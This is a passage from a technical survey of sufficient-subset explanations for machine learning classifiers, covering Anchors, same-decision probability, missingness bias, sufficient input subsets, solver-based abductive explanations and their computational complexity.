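The baseline version takes the least computation to check, but its answer is only as good as the baseline. Common choices are zeros, averages, black pixels and, for language models such as BERT, the placeholder that replaced hidden words during the model's original training. Bassan and colleagues consider the placeholder a natural choice because the model has learned to treat it as a missing word. They also note that trying several baselines reduces the dependence on any one, but is impractical when there are many possible values to cover.

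A feature that already has its baseline value can never appear in a minimal baseline subset, because masking it changes nothing. If the baseline is the average applicant, an explanation for someone with an average income will never include income, even if a lower income would have led to a refusal. For handwritten digits on a black background, a black baseline, which seems the obvious choice, keeps the empty pixels out of every minimal subset. Those pixels can be evidence too, since a 3 is a 3 partly because it lacks the strokes that would make it an 8.

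### Guaranteeing every possible value

The any-value version needs no baseline and no distribution. Its guarantee covers an enormous number of inputs, though, so checking it can be difficult. For a linear model there is a shortcut, which Cavalcante and Rocha use for documents in a citation network. Let $w_i$ be how much the presence of word $i$ adds to the predicted class's lead over a rival class. The words in $S$ stay, and every other word is deleted if that hurts the predicted class and kept if keeping it hurts more. The lead in this worst case is

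$$\sum_{i \in S} w_i + \sum_{i \notin S} \min(0, w_i).$$

Suppose three words contribute 3, 1 and −2. Fixing the first gives 3 + 0 − 2 = 1, so the class still leads and the word is sufficient. Fixing the second gives 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, so that word isn't sufficient. The worst case here covers deleting words from the documents but not adding new ones, so "any value" has a narrower meaning than in the definition. For neural networks, however, checking even one subset can be computationally hard.

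The more common complaint is that the guarantee is too strict. Bassan, Huang and Katz say the resulting explanations are often too large to be informative, and this is the main reason researchers moved to the probabilistic version.

### Anchors

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, developed a well-known method for finding such probabilistic explanations. They had earlier introduced LIME, and one of their complaints about it was that people can't tell which other inputs a LIME explanation applies to.

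An anchor is a rule made of conditions that are true of the input. For "This movie is not bad", which their model classifies as positive, the anchor is the presence of "not" and "bad". On a form, a condition can also be a range, such as a credit score of at most 649. Each rule $A$ has a precision and a coverage:

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(d(z) = d(x) \mid A \text{ holds for } z\bigr), \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(A \text{ holds for } z\bigr).$$

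Precision is how often the decision stays the same when the rule applies, and coverage is how often the rule applies. In the coin-flip example, "feature 1 is 1" has a precision of 0.75 and a coverage of 0.5. Adding "feature 2 is 1" raises the precision to 1 and lowers the coverage to 0.25. The method looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least 0.95.

The method generates the random inputs $z$ differently for each type of data. For text, it replaces the words outside the rule with random words of the same part of speech, favouring words with similar meanings. For tables, it keeps the rule's conditions and samples the rest of the row as a whole from a validation dataset. For images, it keeps some patches and superimposes a different image on the others. Ribeiro and his co-authors admit that these images are bizarre, with beagles' faces appearing underwater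 or on human bodies.

The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. Nobody can compute a rule's precision exactly, so the program estimates it by running the model on samples. It repeatedly samples the rule that currently looks best and the one most likely to be better, until it can tell which is. This is a version of the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler has to find the best of several slot machines in as few plays as possible. The program keeps the ten best rules after each round so that one early mistake doesn't ruin the search. It drops any rule whose coverage is already lower than that of the best anchor so far, since extra conditions can only reduce coverage. A rule that lists every feature of the input always qualifies, so the search always ends. In the paper's experiments, it took between a few seconds and a few minutes.

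One anchor for a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested included "male" and "black". Ribeiro and colleagues took this as a sign that the model would be unfair if courts used it for bail. For a system that answers questions about pictures, the single word "What" was the anchor for the answer "dog", which the system gave even when asked what floor was in the picture.

To test whether anchors help people, the researchers recruited 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students tried to predict what a model would do on new cases, first without explanations and then after seeing one or two, and could answer "I don't know". The table gives the percentage of their predictions that were right, with the percentage of cases they attempted in brackets.

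| Task | No explanation | One LIME explanation | One anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 54.8 (79.6) | 68.3 (89.2) | 100.0 (43.1) |
| Rearrest | 83.1 (63.5) | 98.1 (55.4) | 97.8 (24.6) |
| Questions about picture 1 | 61.5 (39.8) | 57.5 (71.5) | 93.0 (31.9) |
| Questions about picture 2 | 68.4 (30.8) | 76.3 (54.2) | 98.9 (27.3) |

With an anchor, students were almost always right when they answered. They took 4 to 14 seconds per prediction on average, compared to 9 to 29 seconds with LIME. Afterwards, 21 of the 26 students preferred anchors.

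Students shown anchors attempted far fewer cases than students shown LIME explanations. Much of their gain in accuracy seems to come from knowing when not to guess, which is valuable but isn't the same as understanding more of the model. On the rearrest task, students with one LIME explanation were just as accurate and attempted more than twice as many cases. After two explanations on the income task, students with LIME were more accurate (89.9% against 87.4%) and attempted more cases (78.5% against 62.3%). After two explanations on the rearrest task, accuracy fell to 72.9% with LIME but stayed at 95.8% with anchors. With only 26 participants, I would not read much into any single figure.

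but the high accuracy with one anchor does hold across all four tasks.

Anchors are least useful for close decisions. In one of the paper's examples, the income model predicted that a man earned more than $50,000, with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor listed nine of the twelve features on the form, including his race, age range and occupation. A reader learns little from it except that almost any change might alter the prediction.

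### Same-decision probability

Anchors measures precision on inputs that it makes up. *Probabilistic Sufficient Explanations* (Wang, Khosravi and Van den Broeck, 2021) instead considers realistic inputs. Its same-decision probability, $\text{SDP}(S)$, is the probability in the second definition above, with $\mathcal{D}$ as a model of the real data. SDP depends only on the decision, so a score barely above the threshold counts the same as 0.99. It is also very hard to compute exactly. The paper therefore chooses the subset with the highest expected score $E(S)$, the average of $f(z)$ over the same random inputs. $E(S)$ can be computed efficiently for some kinds of model, including the tree-based ones in the paper's experiments.

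A high expected score also guarantees a minimum same-decision probability. If $\tau$ is the decision threshold and $U(S)$ is the highest score possible with $S$ fixed, then for a positive decision

$$\text{SDP}(S) \geq \frac{E(S) - \tau}{U(S) - \tau}.$$

The bound holds because the score is below $\tau$ whenever the decision changes and at most $U(S)$ otherwise, which limits how high the average score can be. In the coin-flip example, let the model return 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, with a threshold of 0.5. Fixing feature 1 gives an expected score of 0.75, so the bound is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The true probability is 0.75, so the bound is correct but loose.

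Wang and colleagues compared their method with Anchors on a model that tells handwritten 3s from 5s. With a precision target of 0.95, Anchors chose subsets whose same-decision probability averaged only 0.66 over 50 images. Subsets of the same size from the new method reached 0.86, and ten pixels were enough for 0.99. Wang and colleagues call Anchors overconfident. That is fair if people read 0.95 as a guarantee about real digits, though the comparison also evaluates Anchors on a distribution it never used. The problem disappeared on census data with 11 features, where anchors of about two features averaged 0.98.

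On the census data, subsets needed 39% of the features on average to guarantee the decision for any values of the remaining features, but only 18% for a same-decision probability of 0.95.

For models that predict a number, such as a price, *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (2021) replaces "the same decision" with a prediction that stays close to the original one. Someone has to choose how close it must be.

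### The same digits under different definitions

A subset that is sufficient in one sense can easily fail in another. Bassan, Eliav and Gur ran three tests on subsets of pixels that Anchors had found for handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset. The prediction stayed the same for 97.5% of the subsets when the other pixels could change by up to 0.12, for 91.1% when they took random values, and for only 16.1% when they turned black. For subsets found by the method of Carter and colleagues, the figures were 98.1%, 90.7% and 46.1%. The first figure in each set may be too high, because that test used an attack to search for a change that would alter the prediction, and the attack can miss one.

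A comparison on MNIST shows how much explanations can differ in size. In *EXP-CAM*, Suhail, Anand and Sethi (2025) trained a small network for each image to produce a mask that keeps as few pixels as possible while preserving the classifier's label and confidence. The masks kept about 1 to 2% of the pixels, or roughly 8 to 16 out of 784. Abductive explanations for the same kind of classifier covered large connected regions of the digit. Suhail, Anand and Sethi conclude that their explanations are sharper and more faithful.

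The two methods offer different guarantees, so the difference in size doesn't support that conclusion. Training checked the masks against blank backgrounds and random noise, while an abductive explanation has to hold for every possible background, including one with a different digit drawn in the free space. Fixing a dozen pixels is very unlikely to preserve the prediction on all of these backgrounds, so an abductive explanation has to fix much more of the image. The comparison also relies on example pictures and gives no sizes for the abductive explanations.

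In another of the paper's examples, masking 95% of a dog photo raised the classifier's confidence from 0.26 to 0.53. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to removing irrelevant background. However, a few patches of dog on a black background look nothing like the photos the classifier learned from, so it isn't clear what its confidence on such an image means.

### Inputs unlike anything in training

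Researchers call inputs like this out of distribution. In *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) use a simple example to explain why they are a problem. Suppose someone trains BERT to classify the sentiment of single words and then explains its predictions by replacing the word with the placeholder. Every explanation depends on the model's score for the placeholder, which never appeared in the sentiment data. The model can't have learned that score from the task, so the score depends largely on things like the random starting weights and the training settings.

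Hase and colleagues object that an explanation found by replacing features partly reflects accidents of training, while people expect it to reflect what the model learned from data. An older objection was that when the score falls, nobody can tell whether the lost information or the strangeness of the input caused it. Hase and colleagues don't find this convincing, because for one trained model, replacing the features undoubtedly caused the fall.

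In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumour". When they black out irrelevant parts of the scan, the prediction changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still visible. By the baseline definition, then, the visible tumour isn't sufficient for the prediction "tumour".

They call this systematic shift missingness bias and measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on masked and on ordinary inputs:

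$$\text{bias} = \sum_k q_k \log \frac{q_k}{p_k},$$

where $p_k$ is the frequency of class $k$ on ordinary inputs and $q_k$ is its frequency on masked ones. If a model predicts "tumour" for half of all ordinary scans but only a tenth of masked ones, the bias is 0.37, and if the frequencies don't change it is 0. Because the formula compares only totals, it misses errors that cancel out, such as equal numbers of scans switching in each direction.

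### Do the remedies work?

One remedy is to choose a better replacement. Hase and colleagues tested five replacement methods on two language models and two datasets, removing 20%, 50% or 80% of the words at random and measuring how often the models still classified the text correctly. Every method removed the same words, so differences in accuracy must come from the replacement. Inserting the placeholder and blocking the model's attention to the removed words worked best. Replacing words with zeros was up to 10 points worse. The most realistic option, averaging the prediction over plausible words that another model suggests, was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best, possibly because plausible words add their own meaning.

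A second remedy is to train the model on masked inputs so that they become familiar. Hase and colleagues added a copy of each training text with most of the words removed and the label unchanged. Accuracy on masked text rose by up to 22.9 points, and the choice of replacement hardly mattered any more. Accuracy on ordinary text fell by 0.7 points on average across six datasets.

Training on masked text also showed that some earlier subsets had only looked sufficient. On one dataset, a random search found subsets that raised the ordinary model's confidence 1.5 points above its level on the full input. In the model trained on masked text, the best subsets from the same search left confidence 15 points below that model's full-input level. Hase and colleagues explain that when inputs are unfamiliar to a model, it is easier to find a subset that pushes the score to an extreme.

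They don't claim that this training removes every influence of the random starting weights. Bassan, Eliav and Gur add that random masking can hide the decisive words while leaving the label unchanged, which may harm the model. They prefer to train the model to choose the subset itself. Both approaches produce a new model, so neither explains the old one.

Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less compute and adjusts the model's outputs without changing the model. If $y$ is the list of raw class scores for a masked input, they replace it with $Wy + b$, choosing $W$ and $b$ so that the adjusted prediction matches the model's prediction on the unmasked input. With two classes, $W$ and $b$ contain only six numbers in total. The method needs no access to the model's internals, and it works better with a separate correction for each level of masking than with a single one. On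 medical images, text and tables, it consistently reduced the bias and often matched or beat remedies that take more compute.

However, the adjustment depends only on the scores, so if a scan with a visible tumour and a scan without one receive the same scores after masking, they also receive the same adjusted scores. The adjustment also changes which subsets count as sufficient, because a patch of the scan that yields "tumour" only after the adjustment was not sufficient for the original classifier.

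## Finding the smallest sufficient part

The whole input is sufficient under every definition, so a lender could give a refused applicant a copy of her own form and truthfully call it a sufficient explanation. Only requiring the explanation to be small rules this out. *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models* (Bassan, Elboher and colleagues, 2026) describes a consensus among researchers that smaller sufficient subsets tend to be more informative.

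A sufficient subset can be minimal without being the smallest. In the toy film review, "The movie was nice, in fact, it was very good", suppose any score of at least 0.65 counts as the same prediction. The pair "very" and "good" is minimal because removing either word lowers the score below 0.65. But "nice" scores 0.7 by itself, so the pair isn't the smallest sufficient subset.

Every smallest sufficient subset is minimal, but a minimal one can be much larger than the smallest. Suppose a lender approves anyone who has a guarantor, and also anyone who meets nine other conditions. If an applicant has a guarantor and also meets all nine conditions, the guarantor alone is the smallest sufficient subset, but the nine conditions together are also minimal, because any eight of them would not ensure approval.

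Trying every subset would find the smallest sufficient one, but a ten-word review has 1,024 subsets and a 150-word review has about $10^{45}$. Practical methods therefore either look for a minimal subset, which may not be short, or work only with models whose structure makes the search easier.

### Taking words out and putting them back

The method of Carter and colleagues, called sufficient input subsets, returns a collection of subsets $S_1, \dots, S_K$ that have no features in common. Ideally, the collection meets three criteria:

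- Each subset is sufficient: $f(x_{S_k}) \geq \tau$.
- No smaller subset inside $S_k$ reaches the threshold $\tau$.
- The features left over, $R$, are not sufficient: $f(x_R) < \tau$.

The last criterion makes the collection complete in one sense, because masking everything in it takes the decision away. The search goes as follows:

1. Start with the full input. Mask each remaining feature in turn, run the model each time, and permanently mask the feature whose loss leaves the highest score. Repeat until no features are left, and record the order. This is backward selection.
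2. Start again from a fully masked input. Restore the features in reverse order, beginning with the one that survived longest, until the score reaches $\tau$. The restored features are a sufficient subset.
3. Mask that subset for good. If the remaining features still reach $\tau$, go back to step 1 with those features only. Otherwise stop.

On the toy review, where masking a word means deleting it, the procedure first removes seven filler words and "nice", in some order, because the score stays at 0.9 without them. Only "very" and "good" remain. Deleting "very" lowers the score to 0.6, while deleting "good" would lower it to 0, so the procedure removes "very" next and keeps "good" the longest.

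With a threshold of 0.85, restoring "good" gives a score of 0.6, which is too low. Restoring "very" as well gives 0.9, so the subset is {very, good}. The rest of the review scores 0.7, which is below the threshold, so the search stops.

With a threshold of 0.6, "good" is enough alone and becomes the first subset. The rest still scores 0.7, so a second sweep finds {nice}. What remains scores 0. The answer is now {good} and {nice}, which omits "very" even though the model returned 0.9 because the review contains "very good". Both answers are correct for their thresholds, but a reader who sees the second one without its threshold could easily misunderstand the model.

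With the threshold at 0.65, the method finds {very, good} first and {nice} second. It removed "nice" early in the first sweep because deleting that word from the full review doesn't lower the model's score. Stopping at the first subset would therefore give the longer of the two explanations.

The sweep should mask everything before rebuilding starts, even if the score drops below the threshold earlier, because the score can rise again. Carter and colleagues show this with a handwritten 9 from the MNIST digits. The network's confidence fell below the threshold of 0.7 partway through the sweep, then recovered as more pixels were masked. Stopping at the first fall would have produced a needlessly large subset.

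Because scores can rise when features disappear, the method satisfies the second criterion only approximately. Removing any single feature from a subset it returns always leaves an insufficient subset, but removing two at once might leave a sufficient one. For example, there might be three features and a threshold of 0.8. All three features together score 0.9, feature 1 alone scores 0.9, features 2 and 3 score 0.6, and every other combination scores 0.5. The sweep masks feature 1 first because that leaves the highest score, so it never tries feature 1 alone and returns all three features.

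The method works as desired for some simple models. If the score is a weighted sum of the features, possibly passed through an increasing function, the first subset contains the largest contributions, and no sufficient subset is smaller. If the score is the maximum of several separate patterns, each sufficient on its own and with no unnecessary parts, the method returns each pattern as its own subset. If the score is the minimum of the patterns, the model needs all of them, and the method returns a single subset that combines them.

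The first sweep over $p$ features takes $p + (p-1) + \dots + 1 = p(p+1)/2$ runs of the model. That is 55 runs for the ten-word review, 11,325 for a review of 150 words and 307,720 for an MNIST image of 784 pixels. Finding $k$ subsets takes on the order of $p^2k$ runs. The runs within one round don't depend on each other, so a graphics processor can do them in parallel, which reduces the waiting time to about $pk$ rounds. Someone who pays per query to use a lender's model would still pay for every run.

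The method also can't explain a model's default decision, the one it makes when every feature is masked. Carter and colleagues mask features with their average values, so if the lender's model approves the average applicant, it also approves the fully masked form, and the method returns nothing for an ordinary approval. They consider this reasonable because it is hard to say which aspect of an input is responsible for a default decision.

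### Comparison with attribution methods

An attribution can also produce a sufficient subset if we sort the features by their attribution values and restore them from the top until the score reaches the threshold. Carter and colleagues compared their method with this procedure on beer reviews. Their networks predicted the reviewer's rating of one aspect of the beer, and the explanations covered strongly positive predictions (0.85 or above) and strongly negative ones (0.45 or below). The table shows the percentage of a review's words in the subsets each method found.

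| Method | Aroma, median | Aroma, longest | Appearance, median | Appearance, longest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficient input subsets | 3.9 | 17.3 | 2.6 | 10.6 |
| Single removal | 5.1 | 18.3 | 3.0 | 14.9 |
| LIME | 7.2 | 84.0 | 3.7 | 98.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.7 | 89.7 | 3.7 | 89.3 |

When the attribution methods could choose only as many words as the sufficient input subsets had, the words they chose often fell far short of the threshold.

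An explanation that includes 98% of a review, as in the worst cases for LIME and integrated gradients, explains very little. However, the set-up put both methods at a disadvantage. Integrated gradients assign a number to each of the 100 coordinates that represent a word, and the researchers added up the absolute values, so a word that lowered the score could rank as high as one that raised it. LIME estimated its numbers by deleting words, whereas the test replaced them with an average word vector.

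Single removal, the simplest alternative, did nearly as well. Its selections were about a third longer than the sufficient input subsets for aroma and only slightly longer for appearance, and computing its ranking takes $p$ runs of the model instead of roughly $p^2/2$. It might be the better choice when the review is long and the model is slow.

The comparison on DNA is more informative because it uses evidence from outside the model. A transcription factor is a protein that attaches to DNA at short, characteristic patterns of letters, and biologists have catalogued many of these patterns in the JASPAR database. Carter and colleagues trained a network on each of 422 datasets, one per transcription factor, to predict whether the protein would attach to a sequence of 101 letters. They explained the sequences with the highest 10% of predictions, usually finding one subset per sequence. They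 then aligned each subset with the known pattern and measured the difference at every position with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows as they become more different.

The sufficient input subsets were significantly closer to the known patterns than the selections of any other method. The selections from integrated gradients were also much longer when they had to meet the same threshold.

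This is evidence of faithfulness only if the networks learned the real binding patterns. Carter and colleagues argue that the networks must have, because their predictions are so accurate. That's a fair argument, but a network could also rely on nearby letters that tend to accompany the pattern, and then the selection closest to the textbook pattern wouldn't be the most faithful one.

Another of their experiments shows that two equally good models may need different words to reach the same prediction. They trained two kinds of network to predict aroma, with almost identical accuracy, and gave each one the sufficient subsets they had found for the other. These subsets were typically not sufficient for the second network. For instance, "very nice" and "delicious" were sufficient only for the network that detects short phrases, which suggests that it had trouble distinguishing praise for the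 aroma from praise in general.

### Several sufficient subsets for one prediction

The method of Carter and colleagues misses some sufficient subsets because the subsets it collects can't share features. Camburu and colleagues illustrate this with the review "Tastes good, refreshing" and a model that scores only taste. "Good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6 if the model can attach them to a word about taste, and when both are present it uses the stronger one. The review therefore scores 0.6 and has two minimal sufficient subsets, {Tastes, good} and {Tastes, refreshing}. The method finds one of them and masks it. This removes "Tastes", so the method can't find the other.

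The same thing could easily happen with a loan form. Suppose high debt together with a short employment history is enough for a refusal, and so is high debt together with a missed payment. The applicant would see one pair and not learn that the other was also enough to refuse her. This problem isn't unique to sufficient input subsets, since many other methods return only one subset.

Carter and colleagues forbid overlaps between subsets to keep the computation manageable and the list short enough to read. If a model approves anyone who meets at least ten of twenty conditions, an applicant who meets all twenty has 184,756 minimal subsets. With a baseline that meets none of the conditions, their method would return only two of these, each containing ten conditions. This omits nearly all of the minimal subsets, but the full list would be too long to read.

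A compromise is to look for the features that all sufficient subsets have in common. Under the any-value definition, a feature belongs to every sufficient subset exactly when the rest of the input isn't sufficient on its own, so one check per feature finds this common core without listing the subsets. Deletion gives the same kind of answer for the beer review. "Tastes" is indispensable because the score is 0 without it, but "good" is not, since the score is still 0.6 when it is removed. The core can be empty, as it is for the twenty conditions, where no single condition is needed.

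### Subsets that come with a proof

The methods so far check a subset by running the model on one masked input. Under the any-value definition, no number of runs can prove that a subset is sufficient when features vary continuously. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) instead translates a neural network into constraints and uses a solver to prove that no counterexample exists.

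*Slice and Explain* (Queiroz, Cavalcante and Rocha, 2026) gives the example of a 30-year-old applicant with an income of 5,000, a job and a good loan history. If the solver proves that the model approves everyone with a job and a good loan history, whatever their income and age within the permitted ranges, then the job and the loan history are a sufficient subset.

The search starts with all features and considers them one at a time. For each feature, the solver looks for an input that matches the original on all the other features still in the subset but receives a different prediction. The search removes the feature if no such input exists and keeps it otherwise. A single pass is enough, because a feature that was needed when many others were fixed will still be needed when fewer are.

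The result is always minimal, but its size depends on the order in which the search tests the conditions. For example, the lender accepts either a guarantor or the nine other conditions together. If the search tests the guarantor first, it drops the guarantor, because the nine conditions guarantee approval without it, and then has to keep all nine. If it tests the guarantor last, it drops the nine conditions one by one and keeps only the guarantor.

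The translation into constraints works for networks made of ReLU units, a common type of unit that outputs its weighted sum $a$ if that is positive and 0 otherwise. If $a$ always lies between a negative number $l$ and a positive number $u$, the output $y$ satisfies

$$y \geq 0, \qquad y \geq a, \qquad y \leq a - l(1-z), \qquad y \leq uz, \qquad z \in \{0, 1\}.$$

These constraints force $y = a$ when $z = 1$ and $y = 0$ when $z = 0$. They are all linear, apart from the requirement that $z$ be 0 or 1. The solver also fixes the features still in the subset to their given values and requires some other class to score at least as high as the predicted one. It then looks for numbers that satisfy all the constraints. The binary variables make this search difficult, because a network with 64 units has up to $2^{64}$ on–off patterns, and in the worst case the solver may have to consider a large share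 of them.

Queiroz and colleagues found that running time can rise steeply as hidden layers are added, even in small networks. They used networks with 16 units per layer and datasets with 9 to 25 features. On one dataset with 14 features, the original method took 32 seconds to compute a fixed batch of explanations with two hidden layers, 150 seconds with three and 6,156 seconds with four. On a heart-disease dataset, the time rose from 10 to 3,318 seconds.

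Their remedy is to cut a feature's range in half and check the halves separately. A guarantee holds for the whole range exactly when it holds for both halves. Within one half, some units may always be on or always off, so they need no switch. Cutting three randomly chosen features reduced the times for the four-layer networks on these two datasets by 37% and 40%. On two of the other three datasets, it made the search slower. Each cut doubles the number of pieces to check, so only a few cuts are practical.

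In *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification*, Gomes, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) try to avoid calling the solver by propagating ranges of values through the network with ordinary arithmetic. In their example, input $x_1$ is between 0 and 0.7 and input $x_2$ is between 0.2 and 0.5. The hidden units compute $h_1 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$, and the two classes score $h_1 + h_2$ and $h_1 - h_2$. For the input (0.7, 0.2), the scores are 1.4 and 0.4, so the network predicts the first class.

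To test whether $x_2$ can be dropped from the explanation, we fix $x_1$ at 0.7 and let $x_2$ vary. Then $h_1$ lies between 0.9 and 1.2, and $h_2$ lies between 0.2 and 0.5. The first class therefore scores at least 1.1 and the second at most 1.0, so we can drop $x_2$ without using a solver. If $x_1$ varies instead, the score ranges of the two classes overlap, and this arithmetic can't show whether $x_1$ can be dropped. It assumes that $h_1$ and $h_2$ vary independently, so the score ranges may overlap even if the first class always wins. The solver then has to decide, but it has tighter ranges to start from.

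Gomes and colleagues report total times for batches of 15 to 180 inputs. Dividing by the number of inputs gives the average seconds per explanation:

| Dataset | Network | Original method | With range arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 64 features | 3 layers of 8 units | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Digits, 64 features | 6 layers of 12 units | 19.5 | 2.1 |
| MNIST, 784 features | 4 layers of 8 units | 73 | 122 |
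| MNIST, 784 features | 6 layers of 8 units | 459 | 126 |

The new method is faster on the larger networks but slower on some of the smaller ones. For the largest MNIST network, it cut solver time from 9,152 seconds to 0.13 seconds. Nearly all of the remaining 2,513 seconds was spent on other work, so a better solver would hardly reduce the total further.

Two minutes per explanation is bearable, but these networks have fewer than a hundred units. Both papers change only the speed of the search, so they produce the same explanations as the original method. Neither paper reports how many features these explanations contain, which is unfortunate because the usual complaint about any-value explanations is that they are too long.

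### Why additive models are easier

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues do report sizes, for a kind of network in which even the smallest sufficient subset is within reach. A neural additive model has a separate small network $f_i$ for each feature and adds up the results:

$$f(x) = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i).$$

Say the model approves an applicant if the total is at least 0. The worst thing that can happen when feature $i$ varies is that $f_i$ falls to its lowest value. This doesn't depend on the other features, so each feature has a fixed cost of being left free:

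$$c_i = f_i(x_i) - \min_{z_i} f_i(z_i).$$

A subset is sufficient exactly when changing the features outside it could together lower the score by no more than $f(x)$, the applicant's margin above 0. Starting with the features that could lower the score least lets us leave out as many as possible.

For example, suppose the margin is 3 and leaving out each of five features reduces it by 4, 3, 1, 1 and 0.5 respectively. Leaving out the last three reduces the margin by 2.5, and the remaining 0.5 is too little to leave out another, so the smallest sufficient subset has two features. If the search started by leaving out the feature that reduces the margin by 3, no margin would be left and the other four features would have to stay. Those four are also a minimal subset, but twice as large.

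The costs are easy to calculate in a linear model, but here each $f_i$ is a neural network, so we can't read off its lowest value directly. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues use a verifier, a program that proves statements about a network's outputs. The verifier checks whether $f_i$ stays above a given number, and each answer halves the range in which the lowest value must lie. The halving stops when the ranges no longer overlap, because the search needs only the order of the costs. A second halving search then finds how many features have to stay. With 30 features, this takes about five checks of the full model instead of 30.

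In the experiments, the left-out features could vary only within a limited distance of their original values, a requirement that is easier to satisfy than the any-value definition. The baseline was the one-pass search, which considered features either in their listed order or starting with those the model was least sensitive to. The table shows the average number of features in an explanation, with the average time in seconds in brackets.

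| Dataset | Smallest subset | One pass, listed order | One pass, least sensitive first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast Cancer | 4.0 (36) | 16.6 (635) | 16.3 (637) |
| Credit | 3.8 (133) | 12.4 (474) | 3.8 (408) |
| FICO HELOC | 5.6 (318) | 15.6 (146) | 9.5 (250) |

In practice, the gap between minimal and smallest explanations is large, at least with a careless order. A sensible order closed the gap almost completely on the Credit data but barely narrowed it on Breast Cancer. The new method was much faster on two datasets and slower on FICO HELOC, perhaps partly because features with nearly equal costs take more halvings to separate.

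To test whether the proofs are worthwhile, the researchers also ran the same search with each call to the verifier replaced by 1,000 evenly spaced sample points. This search took 5 to 7 seconds and produced shorter explanations, with about three features on average, but the verifier could confirm only 31% of them on Credit and 25% on FICO HELOC. Sampling can miss a narrow dip between two points, which makes a feature seem safe to leave out when it isn't. These models are known as easy to interpret because anyone can plot each $f_i$, but the plots usually come from sampling too, so they can miss the same dips.

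An additive model is convenient, but it can't represent "very good" as the toy model treats it, because "very" would have to contribute the same amount with and without "good". The method also still relies on verifiers, which the researchers acknowledge don't yet scale to state-of-the-art models.

Bassan, Elboher and colleagues cite work by Harzli and colleagues (2023) on monotonic networks, in which raising a feature can never lower the score. In these networks, by contrast, sufficiency is easy to certify, presumably because the worst case is always at one end of each feature's range, but finding the smallest sufficient subset remains hard.

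### How hard the problem is

Some of these problems are hard for any algorithm, which limits how much better software can help. Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

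Formally, the question is whether a sufficient subset of at most $k$ features exists:

$$\exists S,\ |S| \leq k, \quad \forall z: \quad d(x_S; z_{\bar S}) = d(x).$$

Barceló and colleagues studied this problem for several types of model in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020). The table combines their results with later ones, following the summaries in both 2026 papers led by Bassan.

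| Model | Check one subset | Find a minimal subset | Find a smallest subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model with yes/no features | polynomial | polynomial | polynomial |
| Decision tree | polynomial | polynomial | NP-hard |
| Neural network | NP-hard | one NP-hard check per feature | $\Sigma_2^P$-hard |

A decision tree is a flow chart of questions that ends in a prediction. Checking whether a subset of features is sufficient is easy, because one only has to confirm that the fixed features rule out every endpoint with a different prediction. Finding the smallest sufficient subset means choosing the fewest features that together rule out all of those endpoints. This is a version of the hitting-set problem, which is NP-hard, so the smallest explanation can be hard to find even for a model that people regard as transparent.

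The problem is hard for neural networks for two reasons. There are exponentially many candidates for $S$ in the formula, and checking each one requires proving a claim about every possible $z$. The problem is called $\Sigma_2^P$-hard, which refers to this combination of "there is" and "for all". As far as anyone knows, it would not be easy even for a machine that could solve any NP problem instantly. Later work found similar hardness for tree ensembles, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

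The problem is harder under the probabilistic definition, even though that definition is less strict. Bassan, Huang and Katz report that Wäldchen and colleagues were the first to study it, in 2021, and proved that it is $\text{NP}^{\text{PP}}$-hard for classifiers written as a list of logical clauses that must all hold. The "PP" reflects the extra work of estimating what share of all possible completions keep the prediction. This hardness carries over to neural networks and tree ensembles. For decision trees, Arenas and colleagues showed in 2022 that finding even a minimal subset is NP-hard, although this is easy under the any-value definition.

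The reason is that fixing one more feature can lower the probability, as it did for the form (1, 1, 0) in the model that approves when at least two of three yes/no features are 1. A feature that looked necessary early in the search may therefore turn out to be unnecessary later, so a single pass may not find a minimal subset. Even repeated passes can end at a subset from which no single feature can be removed, but two together can. Researchers adopted probabilities to get shorter explanations, but they lost the property that made minimal explanations easy to find.

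In their 2026 paper, Bassan, Huang and Katz show that this property returns when the explanation concerns the whole model. They average the probability over all inputs:

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D}}\Bigl[\Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\bigl(d(z) = d(x) \mid z_S = x_S\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This average never falls when $S$ gains a feature. In the three-feature model with fair coin flips, it is 0.5 with nothing fixed, 0.625 with feature 1 fixed, 0.75 with features 1 and 3 fixed, and 1 with all three. Fixing feature 3 makes the prediction less certain for the applicant with the form (1, 1, 0), but the added certainty for other applicants outweighs this.

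As a result, dropping features one at a time finds a minimal subset for the whole model. If $\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed dataset, this takes polynomial time for any model that runs in polynomial time, including neural networks and tree ensembles. It also takes polynomial time for decision trees when the features are independent. The paper proves similar results for contrastive sets.

The gains between 0.5, 0.625, 0.75 and 1 are 0.125, 0.125 and 0.25, so they don't shrink as features are added. Bassan, Huang and Katz prove that this holds whenever the features are independent. They use this to show that, when the dataset is fixed, adding the best feature at each step gives a subset whose size is within a constant factor of the smallest sufficient subset. The factor may be large, because it depends on the data and on how much a feature's gain grows when other features are already included.

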